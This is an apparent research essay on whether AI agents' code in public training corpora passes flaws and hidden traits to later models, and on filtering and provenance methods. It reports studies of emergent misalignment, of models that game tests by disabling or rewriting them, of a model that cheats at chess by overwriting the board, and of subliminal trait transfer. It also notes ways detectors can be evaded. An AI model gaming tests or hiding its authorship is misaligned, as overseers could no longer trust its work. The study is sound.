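Mistakes by agents could have a different effect because a model wrote the code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many were about villains or domination. Fine-tuning three open models on these documents, paired with suitable requests, produced little coherent misalignment. The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with fewer than a tenth of its answers incoherent. The rate was only 4.0% at the same training settings when the pairs were based on random documents, so the content mattered too.

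Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the decisive difference was the structure of the answers or the way a model phrases them. If phrasing is decisive, a flaw in agent-written code could affect a model's general behaviour even if the same flaw in human code doesn't. If structure is decisive, ordinary source files are less likely to have an effect, whoever wrote them, because they lack the structure of an assistant's answer. Published session logs and fine-tuning examples made from pull requests would be more likely to have one.

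### Insecure code in a mixture

A public corpus contains far more than insecure code, so the effect of dilution matters. *Conditional misalignment* tested mixtures of the insecure examples and ordinary helpful conversations. In every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

But the misalignment still appeared when a standing instruction told the models to put their answers into a template that looked like Python code. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. A model could therefore pass an ordinary safety test and still misbehave in settings that resemble its coding data, which is where a coding agent does most of its work.

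That 5% is close to the 6% of functions that a scanner flagged in CodeSearchNet, but the two mixtures are very different. In the experiment, all the code was insecure and all the harmless examples were conversations, so anything that looked like code was a reliable sign of bad behaviour. Public code contains many safe programs alongside the flawed ones.

Wang and colleagues ran a closer comparison, varying the shares of secure and insecure code in a dataset of 6,000 coding answers. When 75% of the answers were insecure, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned. At 5%, its misalignment score was zero, but the toxic persona feature was already more active.

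Further training can also remove most of the effect. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1%. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that well-behaved examples of almost any kind restored alignment, even examples from a different kind of task. Questions that use the template can still elicit a little misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of these questions after training on 10,000 helpful conversations.

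These rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and they depend heavily on the test. Most of the experiments used only a few open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, and another language model graded the answers.

### Test-gaming

An agent games a test when it makes the test pass without solving the task, for example by rewriting the test or hard-coding the expected answer. This can be visible in public code. If filedrop's agent could not fix a failing download test, it might change the test to always pass, and a later model could learn from that change.

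In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined how a few such examples affect later training. They asked models to combine a set of numbers into a target value using basic arithmetic. The models wrote their solution in one file and could also edit the test file. A separate check, hidden from the models, showed whether the arithmetic was correct.

The team collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, so the filter could not remove them.

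After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never cheated. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation, but it had not learned to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated with or without the fine-tuning. Two of the eight models that the team trained without the fine-tuning learned to cheat.

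The examples also seem to have influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned without examples changed the target number. The tendency to cheat reportedly carried over to other programming problems as well.

A company that fine-tunes a model on accepted pull requests uses a similar filter if it checks only that the tests pass. Human reviewers may catch some of the cheating, and a lower share of cheating examples might have less effect. When Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on datasets of 2,000 examples each, the models learned to cheat more slowly with 5% cheating examples than with 10% or 20%.

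Training on code that games tests can lead to other kinds of dishonesty, but apparently not to the malice in Betley's experiment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that changed, skipped or otherwise cheated the tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment measure, but it more often claimed to know things it could only have found out with tools it didn't have, and removed safety checks when this helped it reach a goal.

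None of these experiments measured whether a model trained on careless code also starts to ignore instructions such as "run the tests before every commit". There is better evidence for the concern about test-gaming.

### Traits in unrelated output

Subliminal learning could transmit a disposition even if the code shows no sign of it. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. The team removed explicit references to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then preferred owls too. Askin and colleagues report that, in the same study, students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. A scanner that looks for vulnerabilities or altered tests would not find such a signal.

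Part of the signal may be in how often the teacher makes certain choices. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers in a teacher's sequences with random ones that occurred as often as the originals. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In code, a comparable signal could be how often an agent chooses one harmless variable name over another.

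More complicated traits can also pass from one model to another through number sequences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) made Qwen3.6-27B cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board position, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Student models trained on these sequences cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of non-cheating teachers.

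These students had more information than public code provides, because they were trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at every position. Public code contains only the tokens the agent chose. In another experiment from the same study, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the probabilities did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, while the rate for students trained on only the chosen tokens peaked at 17.0%, even with a training set 50 times as large.

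Probabilities aren't always necessary, though. A teacher model trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers raised a student model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

### Why a shared base model matters

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why this matters, which a simplified case illustrates. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training on a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, let J be the matrix describing how small weight changes alter the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd.

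If the student learns to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, one training step changes its weights by

s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The product of the two changes is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the trait doesn't affect the output, Jd is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The same argument applies to good traits, so code from a careful agent could make a student with the same base model more careful.

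The argument covers only small changes and doesn't predict how strongly a trait will appear in the student's behaviour. It also gives no guarantee if the student starts with different weights from the teacher, because its outputs then respond differently to weight changes.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the models must have in common. They measured how much more likely the student became to name the teacher's favourite animal than comparison students that had trained on ordinary number sequences:

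| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
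| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is much weaker. In OLMo, the same starting weights gave no clear advantage once the training corpora differed. Separate pretraining may make two models too different for their shared starting weights to help.

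Experiments with larger models also found weaker transfer between different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students were trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named the cat as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, and a Llama student did so in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls*, the gain in letter counting did not pass to a model with a different base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to components of the signal specific to one model.

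Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text, which can carry more meaning than a list of numbers. Public repositories contain code as well as prose, such as comments and READMEs, so the results for numbers may underestimate how easily a trait could pass between companies' models.

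### From the laboratory to a public corpus

| | In most of the experiments | In a public corpus | Likely effect on transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The flawed examples or the teacher's output make up all or much of the data | One model's code is a small part of the data | Weaker |
| Authors | One teacher with one trait | Many people and agents, often in the same file | Probably weaker, but untested |
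| Base model | Teacher and student share one | Often different, but possibly shared within a company | Much weaker unless shared |
| Training stage | A short period of fine-tuning | Mainly pretraining, sometimes later stages | Unclear |
| Later post-training | Little or none | Extensive | Usually weaker, but stronger if it rewards cheating |

In a hypothetical corpus where agents wrote 10% of the tokens and one company's agents wrote a quarter of those, that company's agents would have supplied 2.5% of the corpus, whereas the teacher in the number experiments supplied all the training data. Developers also edit agents' code and give different agents different instructions, which could weaken any signal from one model.

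The effect of the training stage is harder to predict. Many of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas pretraining changes all of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer entirely to LoRA in its title. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the only cause.

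Askin and colleagues ran a small pretraining experiment with an artificial language and a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. They varied the share of pretraining examples labelled "misaligned", then aligned the model and fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task. On a hard task, a larger share of misaligned pretraining examples made the misalignment spread further. Code in a pretraining corpus could similarly make a model more vulnerable to bad fine-tuning later, without causing bad behaviour by itself. But the "misaligned" examples in this experiment were an alternative set of answers with no harmful meaning.

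The most worrying case is a company that builds its next agent on the same base model as its current one, then continues training on recent public code, much of which the current agent wrote. The agent's code would make up a larger share of this data than of a full pretraining corpus. Individual developers' quirks might largely cancel out over millions of files, but a trait of the agent would push training in the same direction throughout. If the trait survived post-training, the new agent could pass it on to later models.

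Filters that remove visibly bad code might not prevent this. Askin and colleagues cite a study in which models trained in realistic environments became misaligned even after the researchers removed the episodes that contained reward hacking. Inspecting the trained model may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone. However, the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal, and carelessness may be harder to recognise.

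Transmission is much less likely when a company pretrains a new model from fresh random weights. The mathematical argument no longer guarantees any transfer, and the results for different Pythia models suggest a small effect even when the teacher writes all the training data. In a real corpus, other authors would dilute the signal, and post-training would probably suppress much of what remained. But reinforcement learning with tests that a model can game could strengthen even a weak tendency to do so.

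Even if two successive agents shared a disposition, public code would not be the most likely cause. Private training on the older model's answers would give a more concentrated signal and could include that model's token probabilities. To test the effect of public code alone, researchers could train two copies of one base model, each on repositories from a different agent, where only one of the agents games tests in other work. They would first remove all visible test-gaming from the repositories, then mix the remaining code with human code in realistic proportions and give both copies the same post-training. If the copies then differed in how often they gamed tests, the code would have transmitted more than its visible patterns.

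## Filtering agent-written code out of training data

A company that builds a training corpus can remove code because an agent wrote it or because the code is bad. Filedrop's path check qualifies on both counts, but people also write unsafe checks, and much agent-written code is perfectly good. The two kinds of filter therefore address different harms:

| Possible harm | Removing agent-written code | Removing bad code |
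|---|---|---|
| Unsafe path checks | Removes the agents' copies but not people's | Removes both, if the filter can detect the flaw |
| Uniform names and comments | Helps | Does nothing, because each file is fine by itself |
| Calls to an outdated function | Helps only if agents use it more than people do | Helps if a tool flags the function |
| "Do not stop to ask for confirmation" | Removes the copies that agents drafted | Does nothing without a special rule |
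| Loss of rare patterns | Helps | May do harm by favouring conventional code |
| Traits hidden in harmless-looking code | Helps | Does nothing |

### Date cut-offs

The simplest way to exclude agents' work is to use only code from before agents existed. This works even when nothing in the code identifies its author. The Stack v2 in effect has such a cut-off because it ends in September 2023, and developers were still training models on it in 2026. A company that also wanted to exclude answers pasted from ChatGPT would have to stop at November 2022.

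Filtering by date requires reliable dates. An old crawl cannot contain newer code, but a new crawl relies on commit dates, which come from the developer's computer and which anyone can change. A repository's start date is an even weaker guide, since a ten-year-old project may contain a file that an agent wrote yesterday. A collector with the full history would have to restore each project to its last commit before the cut-off.

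The drawbacks of a cut-off grow every year. The corpus contains no examples of programming languages or frameworks that first appeared after the cut-off. Interfaces also change, so if the library with the function `open_share()` introduced its safer replacement after the cut-off, even the human code in the corpus uses only the old function. A real example, given by He et al., comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Older code calls a method that version 2.0 removed, so a model that learned from that code may write programs that fail.

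A corpus also lacks any security fixes made after it ends, so it contains only the flawed versions of those files. Jahanshahi and Mockus found outdated files like these in The Stack v2, and their number can only rise as people discover more flaws in the same frozen code.

Agents can make up for some of this by reading a new library's documentation while they work. A company could also apply the cut-off only to established languages, which have plenty of older code, and accept recent code for everything else. But the exceptions would be the areas where people have written the least code and agents may have written most of the examples.

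### Visible markers

A company that wants recent human code could instead remove code that carries an agent's mark. It would need to search in several places, because different agents leave different traces. In GitHub searches by Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code's usual email address had about 2.7 million matches, but only 20,700 pull requests came from branches with its usual prefix. Codex's email address had only 305 matches, but 2.1 million pull requests came from branches with its prefix.

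*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a survey of more than 180 million repositories, reports that searching pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code users found through commits, while searching commits misses nearly all Codex users. Even a combined search has gaps because, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the command-line version of Codex leaves no trackable mark by default.

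The company must also decide how much to remove when it finds a mark. In the earlier example of three projects, agents wrote 100,000 of the million tokens, but all three projects had traces of agents. A rule that drops every such project would discard the whole corpus, including 885,000 tokens that people wrote for the old library. Removing only the lines from marked commits would keep most of that code, but could leave programs incomplete.

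A filter that relies on markers also catches agent-written code only when the use of an agent is disclosed. It would remove filedrop, whose commits name the agent, but keep an identical project whose owner had turned the signature off.

Agents may also be recognisable from their commits and pull requests. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of five agents submitted a pull request. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, is 97.2%. But the classifier does not distinguish agents from people. It also uses commit patterns and pull-request descriptions, which a snapshot of the code does not include.

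### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector estimates who wrote a file from its text alone, so it could also find unmarked code. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector from two copies of a small code model. They trained one copy further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files, then compared how well each predicts a new file. As in the membership test with a reference model, the score is the average difference in log probability per token. A high score means the copy trained on AI-written code predicts the file better. Six methods that relied on a model's predictions without this training did no better than chance.

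To make AI-written test files, one model summarised a human-written file and another wrote a new program from the summary. In other tests, models changed or completed human files. The team set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human files:

| How the AI produced the file | Share that the detector caught |
|---|---|
| Wrote it from a summary, using models from the training data | 79.4% |
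| Wrote it from a summary, using four other models | 80.1% |
| Wrote its own version after reading the human file | 74.2% |
| Refactored the human file in place | 31.3% |
| Completed the human file | 12.0% |
| Filled gaps in the human file | 5.7% |

The detector worked well on code from new models but poorly on files that still contained human code. A version that scored blocks of eight lines detected more of the completed files (25.5%) and gap-filled files (11.2%), but still missed most of both. These tests don't cover the reverse case, where a person edits an agent's file.

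The detector also relied heavily on comments. When the team left comments out of the score, the average share it caught fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Filedrop's four-line comments would probably make it easier to detect, and deleting them could get it past the filter.

The versions of the detector wrongly flagged only 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The rate varied by language, however, and one version flagged 4.3% of the Dart files. A corpus builder that used a single threshold would therefore lose more human code in some languages than in others.

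Performance dropped sharply on AI-written code from another dataset, built by Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) for *Droid*. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files, and 94.0% after training on examples from that dataset. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between human and AI code in such datasets comes from how the datasets' makers generated the AI code. *Droid* reports that developers can fool most detectors by making a model's output look more human, although training the detectors on a few such examples largely solves this.

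### Unfamiliar languages and kinds of software

Most other studies report the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). For AI-written code, precision (P) is the share of flagged files that an AI wrote, and recall (R) is the share of AI-written files that the detector flags. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for AI-written and human-written code. Random guessing scores roughly 0.5 in the two-way tests below.

For the 2026 competition SemEval Task 13, teams trained detectors on Python, C++ and Java solutions to algorithmic problems, but the test also included other languages, research code and production software. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a detector that scored 0.993 on familiar data but 0.845 on the test. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.789.

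The detector in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, by Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), scored 0.48 at the usual threshold, no better than guessing. It scored 0.70 when the team set the threshold to flag a file only at full confidence. A corpus builder would not know which threshold to choose without labelled examples from the corpus, and recent public code lacks reliable labels.

Results were worse in *AICD Bench* (2026), by Orel, Azizov and colleagues, a collection of two million samples that includes code from 77 models. The average detector scored 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of software, 0.42 on unfamiliar languages and about 0.2 on unfamiliar kinds of software. Because that last score is far below guessing, a filter tested only on familiar code could do more harm than good.

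The same benchmark has a test with four categories: human, AI-written, mixed and deliberately disguised code. The best detector put 23% of human files in the wrong category. It also labelled 58% of the mixed files as fully AI-written, but this error matters less for a filter that removes both kinds. A model had completely rewritten many of the benchmark's mixed files, which may be why the mixed files were easier to catch than the completed files in the previous study.

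Finding the AI-written part of a file is harder still. The better of two detectors reached an F1 of 0.56 for individual lines on *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026), a set of Python files that alternate between human and AI lines. A company could not rely on such a detector to remove only an agent's lines.

New models may also make detectors less accurate. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), detectors tested on code from models they had not been trained on did worst on Llama and o3-mini and best on GPT-4o. Djire (2026) argues in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* that detectors become obsolete as models change. But the study used only 18 programming problems, and its code came from older models such as StarCoder and ChatGPT, so it did not measure how accuracy changes with newer models. Two of its three dedicated detectors labelled nearly every program as AI-written, so using them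 as filters would have discarded almost all the human code.

### What remains after filtering

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 files of equal size, 400 of them written by agents. A detector that removes 80% of the agent files and 5% of the human files leaves 80 agent files and 570 human files. The agent share falls from 40% to 80/650, or 12.3%. If the detector removes only 50% of the agent files, 200 of the remaining 770 files are by agents, or 26.0%.

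If the detector removes a fraction c of agent files and wrongly removes a fraction f of human files, the relative survival rate r in the earlier formula for data selection is (1 − c)/(1 − f).

These shares can replace α in the recursion for the unsafe path check. As before, people write the check in 10% of their services, the first agents write it in 30%, and κ is 1.5:

| Filter | Agent share | Rate in the next model | Long-run rate | κ needed for a takeover |
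|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 2.17 |
| Catches 50% | 26.0% | 22.8% | 18.2% | 3.00 |
| Catches 80% | 12.3% | 18.7% | 16.1% | 4.74 |
| Removes only agent files, and all of them | 0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 10.00 |

Even the weaker detector achieves more than half of the possible reduction in the long-run rate. But a perfect detector still leaves the check's rate at 15%, because the model learns the flaw from human-written code and amplifies it. Removal by origin works better for habits that only agents have. A stock phrase with no human source needs a κ of 2.5 to survive in the unfiltered corpus, but 8.1 after filtering with the better detector.

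The calculation assumes that the unsafe check is equally common in the agent files that the detector misses, and that agents always write 40% of the files before filtering. If they wrote 800 of the 1,000, the better detector would discard almost two thirds of the corpus, and agents would still have written 160 of the remaining 350 files, or 45.7%. If agents wrote only 20 files, the same filter would remove 16 of them along with 49 human files. In a corpus like The Stack v3, where the agent share is probably small, such a filter could easily discard more human code than agent code.

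Published error rates give an equally wide range of outcomes. If a filter caught 80.1% of agent-written files, the published rate for whole files by new models, and wrongly flagged 1% of human files, the agent share in the example would fall to 11.8%. If every AI-written file were instead partly written by a person and completed by a model, the detection rate would be 12.0%, and 37.2% of the remaining files would contain some AI-written code.

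In the competition test, Chauhan and Nur's detector caught 93.8% of AI-written files but kept only 76.0% of human-written ones. Filtering with it would reduce the agent share to 5.2%, the lowest of these results, but would remove 144 of the 600 human-written files.

### Compilation, tests and scanners

A quality filter also removes people's mistakes. Suppose a scanner removes half of all unsafe path checks, regardless of who wrote them, so that s, the relative acceptance rate in the earlier formula, is 0.5. With an agent share of 40% and a κ of 1.5, the long-run rate falls from 22.5% to about 6.9%, well below the 15% that remains after removing all agent-written code. For a flaw that people also write, a mediocre scanner can therefore be more useful than a perfect authorship detector.

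Each quality filter has its own blind spots, though:

| Filter | What it can remove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Syntax errors and, in some languages, type errors | Flaws in valid programs, such as filedrop's path check |
| Tests | Code that fails the available tests | Untested behaviour and solutions that cheat |
| Security scanner | Code that matches known risky patterns | Many missing checks and unfamiliar flaws |
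| Scoring by a model | Code that the model rates poorly | Flaws that the model does not notice |

Checking that code compiles takes little compute but removes few serious problems. Even when the check removes syntax errors, the effect on the trained model can be small, as in the experiment that He and colleagues cite. A strict compilation rule can also reject good code because a library is missing.

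Tests reveal more, but the corpus builder must first install each project's libraries and run its code safely. Many small projects have no tests, so requiring them would change the kinds of software the model learns from. Code can also pass weak tests, or pass by cheating, as some solutions did in the data that Khalifa and colleagues collected.

Security scanners can check code without running it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) uses Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns. The paper recommends such tools as a quick first check of large training sets but notes that they cannot catch every kind of poisoned example. They can also fail to detect ordinary flaws, such as the missing memory check in C.

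The experiment by Xia and Alalfi, which gave only weak evidence that such a filter improves security, also tested whether the filter makes the model's programs less correct. They expected the smaller corpus to reduce correctness but saw no decline. However, both models wrote mostly incorrect programs, so this result does not show that filtering leaves correctness unharmed.

The filter also discarded functions that had been wrongly flagged, because nearly 7,000 functions were too many to check by hand. If a scanner flags most code that runs shell commands, for instance, filtering could remove much of what a model needs to learn that task. Model developers could avoid this by adding safe examples of the same task, or by keeping pairs of flawed and repaired code for fine-tuning.

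Neither experiment compared removal by quality with removal by origin. Researchers could train separate models on three copies of the same corpus, one without agent-written files, one without files that a scanner flagged, and one with an equal amount of code removed at random. The random removal would show how much of any effect came from having less data.

### Scoring and rewriting

Researchers can use model-based scores to select useful code even when they cannot run it. Tu and colleagues used a language model to help select a set of algorithmic code, and training on it improved a small model's test results. But the selection favoured a particular kind of code, so the improvement may not have come from removing bad code.

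Rewriting keeps the content of a flawed file but changes how it is written. Orel and colleagues describe Swallow Code, a collection of human-written programs that the model Llama 3.3 70B rewrote to a higher standard. A rewriting model could replace an old function call or repair filedrop's path check, saving an example that a filter would discard. It could also miss the flaw and repeat it in tidier code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found that some security corrections introduced new weaknesses, so rewritten code needs its own tests.

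Using a model to rewrite training code conflicts with removing code by origin. If a company rewrites all its human-written code this way, the corpus may have fewer bugs but more of the model's style. An authorship detector might then flag nearly everything, even though people designed the original programs.

### Down-weighting and limits on copies

A company can multiply a file's contribution to the training loss by a weight instead of simply keeping or deleting the file.

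In the example with 1,000 files, the better detector flags 320 agent files and 30 human ones. If each flagged file is weighted at one quarter, the effective agent share is 160/737.5, or 21.7%. That is higher than the 12.3% after deletion, but the model can still learn from the 350 flagged files. The company could get a similar result by training on the unflagged files four times and the flagged files once.

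Down-weighting suits an uncertain detector, because a false alarm then only reduces good code's influence on training instead of removing the code. If a test has confirmed a flaw, the company has no reason to keep the flawed code, even at a lower weight.

Limiting the number of near-identical copies in a corpus can reduce an agent's influence without identifying who wrote the code. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 file servers, of which 300 are copies of one unsafe template and the other 700 are safe and distinct. A limit of 20 copies would reduce the unsafe share from 30% to 2.8%. The limit would also apply to templates that people copied from a tutorial.

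Limiting the number of copies of a template only works if the software detects them, and the usual comparison of five-token runs misses many. A looser comparison would find more copies but would also group standard code that happens to be similar. The limit could apply to functions rather than whole files, since agents may insert the same function into otherwise different projects.

### A reserve of human code

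Old snapshots can also serve as a permanent reserve of human code, which lowers α in the recursion. They also give researchers a baseline for how often people wrote a particular flaw before agents were common.

A fixed reserve of human-written code becomes less effective as agents publish more. To keep the agent share at 20%, a company needs four human tokens for every agent token, so a reserve of 100 billion tokens would balance only 25 billion tokens of agent-written code. Training on the reserve four times would balance 100 billion, but the repetitions would add no new human ideas or knowledge of recent software.

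It is hard to verify that new code was written by a human. The absence of an agent's marker is weak evidence, and a detector's classification of a file as human-written is not much stronger if the file mixes human and agent code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* warns that agents' code may have contaminated datasets of supposedly human work, including one with 6,618 pull requests. A detector trained on contaminated data learns to treat some agent-written code as human.

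A company could pay programmers to write new code under conditions that rule out AI assistance. This would be far too expensive for a whole corpus, but it could provide a few thousand good examples for each new language or interface. Those examples probably would not be enough by themselves, since a little verified data did not prevent the decline in the closed-loop experiment by Song and colleagues.

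The reserve must also contain good code. Human-written code can have flaws, such as unsafe path checks, so a company would still need to scan the reserve and update it when people discover new flaws.

### The case for keeping agent-written code

Companies already train models on large amounts of synthetic code, which suggests that AI authorship alone is a poor reason to discard a file. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite ProSec, a dataset of synthetic programs based on common weaknesses. Fine-tuning on it improved the security of models' code by up to 25.2% compared with earlier datasets.

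Published agent-written code can include developers' corrections, which may give it an advantage over code that a model writes only for training. A filter that removed every file an agent had touched would also remove the agents' security fixes, and it might leave too little code to learn from for new frameworks.

The comparison with deliberate synthetic data has limits. The creators of such data choose the model and the tasks, can test every program, and decide how much of the output to use. A crawler collects whatever developers publish, including thousands of versions of the same mistake. Filedrop has had one user and has not been tested for security, while a program in a well-made synthetic dataset may have passed many security tests.

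A reasonable policy would therefore keep agent-written code that passes strong tests, limit near-identical copies and adjust the code's weight in training. It would remove code based on its origin only when the origin matters, such as when a company continues training its current model on code that model wrote. A quality filter may miss a hidden trait in that code, but a company can exclude its own agent's code only if it can identify that code.

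## Recording which code an agent wrote

A company that wants to exclude its own agent's code from a corpus has to identify that code. Detectors can only estimate authorship from the text. A provenance record, which is information kept with code about who or what wrote it, could establish authorship if it were still attached when the code entered the corpus.

Suppose filedrop's owner asks an agent to let interrupted downloads resume. The agent writes a 60-line function, the owner rewrites ten of the lines, and a friend tests the result. A useful record of this change would include:

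- the model and its version, so that a company can exclude its own model's code and researchers can compare one model generation with the next
- the lines the agent wrote, so that a filter can remove them and keep the rest of the file
- the lines a person changed afterwards
- any review, including who did it and what they tested

Claude Code's commit trailer gives only the model and its version, so it would attribute the owner's ten lines to the agent and leave out the friend's tests.

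### Line-level records

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format published in January, covers more of this list. A record labels the author of each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model, the agent's version and the commit, and link to the conversation that produced the code. The format has no field for review, and "mixed" doesn't show which changes a person made.

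Most of these details are optional. The draft's shortest example contains a file name, a line range and the label "ai", but no model or commit. The draft is also unfinished in small ways. For example, it uses the version number "0.1.0" in its examples, which is invalid under its formal definition. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology guide, rated the format "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams that want to trace agents' changes.

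To find out who wrote a line, a researcher would use `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then look up the record for that commit. This fails if the recorded commit no longer exists, which can happen because many projects squash a pull request's commits into a single new one. Cursor lets toolmakers decide where to store records and how to handle such changes. The tool *agentdiff* gives each record its own identifier, so the record doesn't disappear with the old commit, but software still has to work out which lines of the new commit the record describes.

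Another tool, *git-ai*, stores authorship in Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it. By default, Git doesn't download notes with a repository, so a crawler would have to request them separately. Git also doesn't move notes to the new commit after a squash by default.

A record can also include a hash, a short fingerprint of the lines, which lets software recognise them in another file. The hash in Cursor's example has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. If a collector had 100 million of these hashes, an unrelated piece of code would match one of them by chance about 2.3% of the time. A longer hash would prevent these chance matches, but changing a single variable name would still produce a completely different hash.

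### From the commit to the corpus

| What happens to the function | Commit trailer | Line-level record in Git notes | Watermark in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner squashes its commits | Survives if the new message includes it | Lost unless a tool moves it | Unchanged |
| Someone reformats the file | `git blame` leads to the wrong commit | `git blame` leads to the wrong commit | Often weaker |
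| Another developer copies it | Lost | Lost unless a hash matches | Survives in long passages |
| A corpus keeps only the latest files | Lost, unless a commit identifier leads back to it | Lost, unless a commit identifier leads back to it | Unchanged |

A label inside the file would survive copying and snapshots better than a record in the commit history. Linux already puts short licence identifiers in its source files. But a filter for generated files, such as UltraData-Code's, could discard a good file because of an accurate label. A standard tag that corpus builders recognised would let them choose what to do with the file.

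Projects could also store line-level records as ordinary files. The collector would then have to read the records before filtering, since The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code both drop long JSON files.

### Signatures

Anyone can write a false trailer or record. A cryptographic signature makes changes detectable, because it matches only the exact content that the holder of a secret key signed. If filedrop's owner signs a commit, others can check that someone with the owner's key signed it, but not whether the owner or an agent wrote the code. A build attestation, a signed statement about how a program was built, links the finished program to its source code but also doesn't show who wrote that code.

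An agent's maker could sign a statement that its model produced particular lines. This would be fairly reliable for an agent that runs on the maker's servers. On a developer's computer, the developer could alter the code before the agent requested the signature, or delete the statement. A missing signature therefore wouldn't show that a person wrote the code. Squashing commits also creates a new commit, which the old signatures don't cover.

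### Watermarks in code

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens, so it travels with the text. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the possible next tokens count as "green". The software then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2).

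Without a watermark, about half the tokens are green and z is close to zero. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.24, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

Code leaves less room for such a bias because the next token is often fixed. A closing bracket has to match the opening one, and a variable needs the same name each time. Suppose a watermarked model picks green 75% of the time where it has a real choice, and half the time elsewhere. If it has a choice at 60% of tokens in prose and 20% in code, then 65% of the prose tokens and 55% of the code tokens will be green:

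| Text | Expected z for 200 tokens | Tokens needed for a z of 4.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4.24 | 200 |
| Code | 1.41 | 1,800 |
| Code, after changes to half of the free choices | 0.71 | 7,200 |

The surplus of green tokens is a third as large in code, so the detector needs nine times as much text. All 5,000 tokens of filedrop might be enough, but a single function usually wouldn't be.

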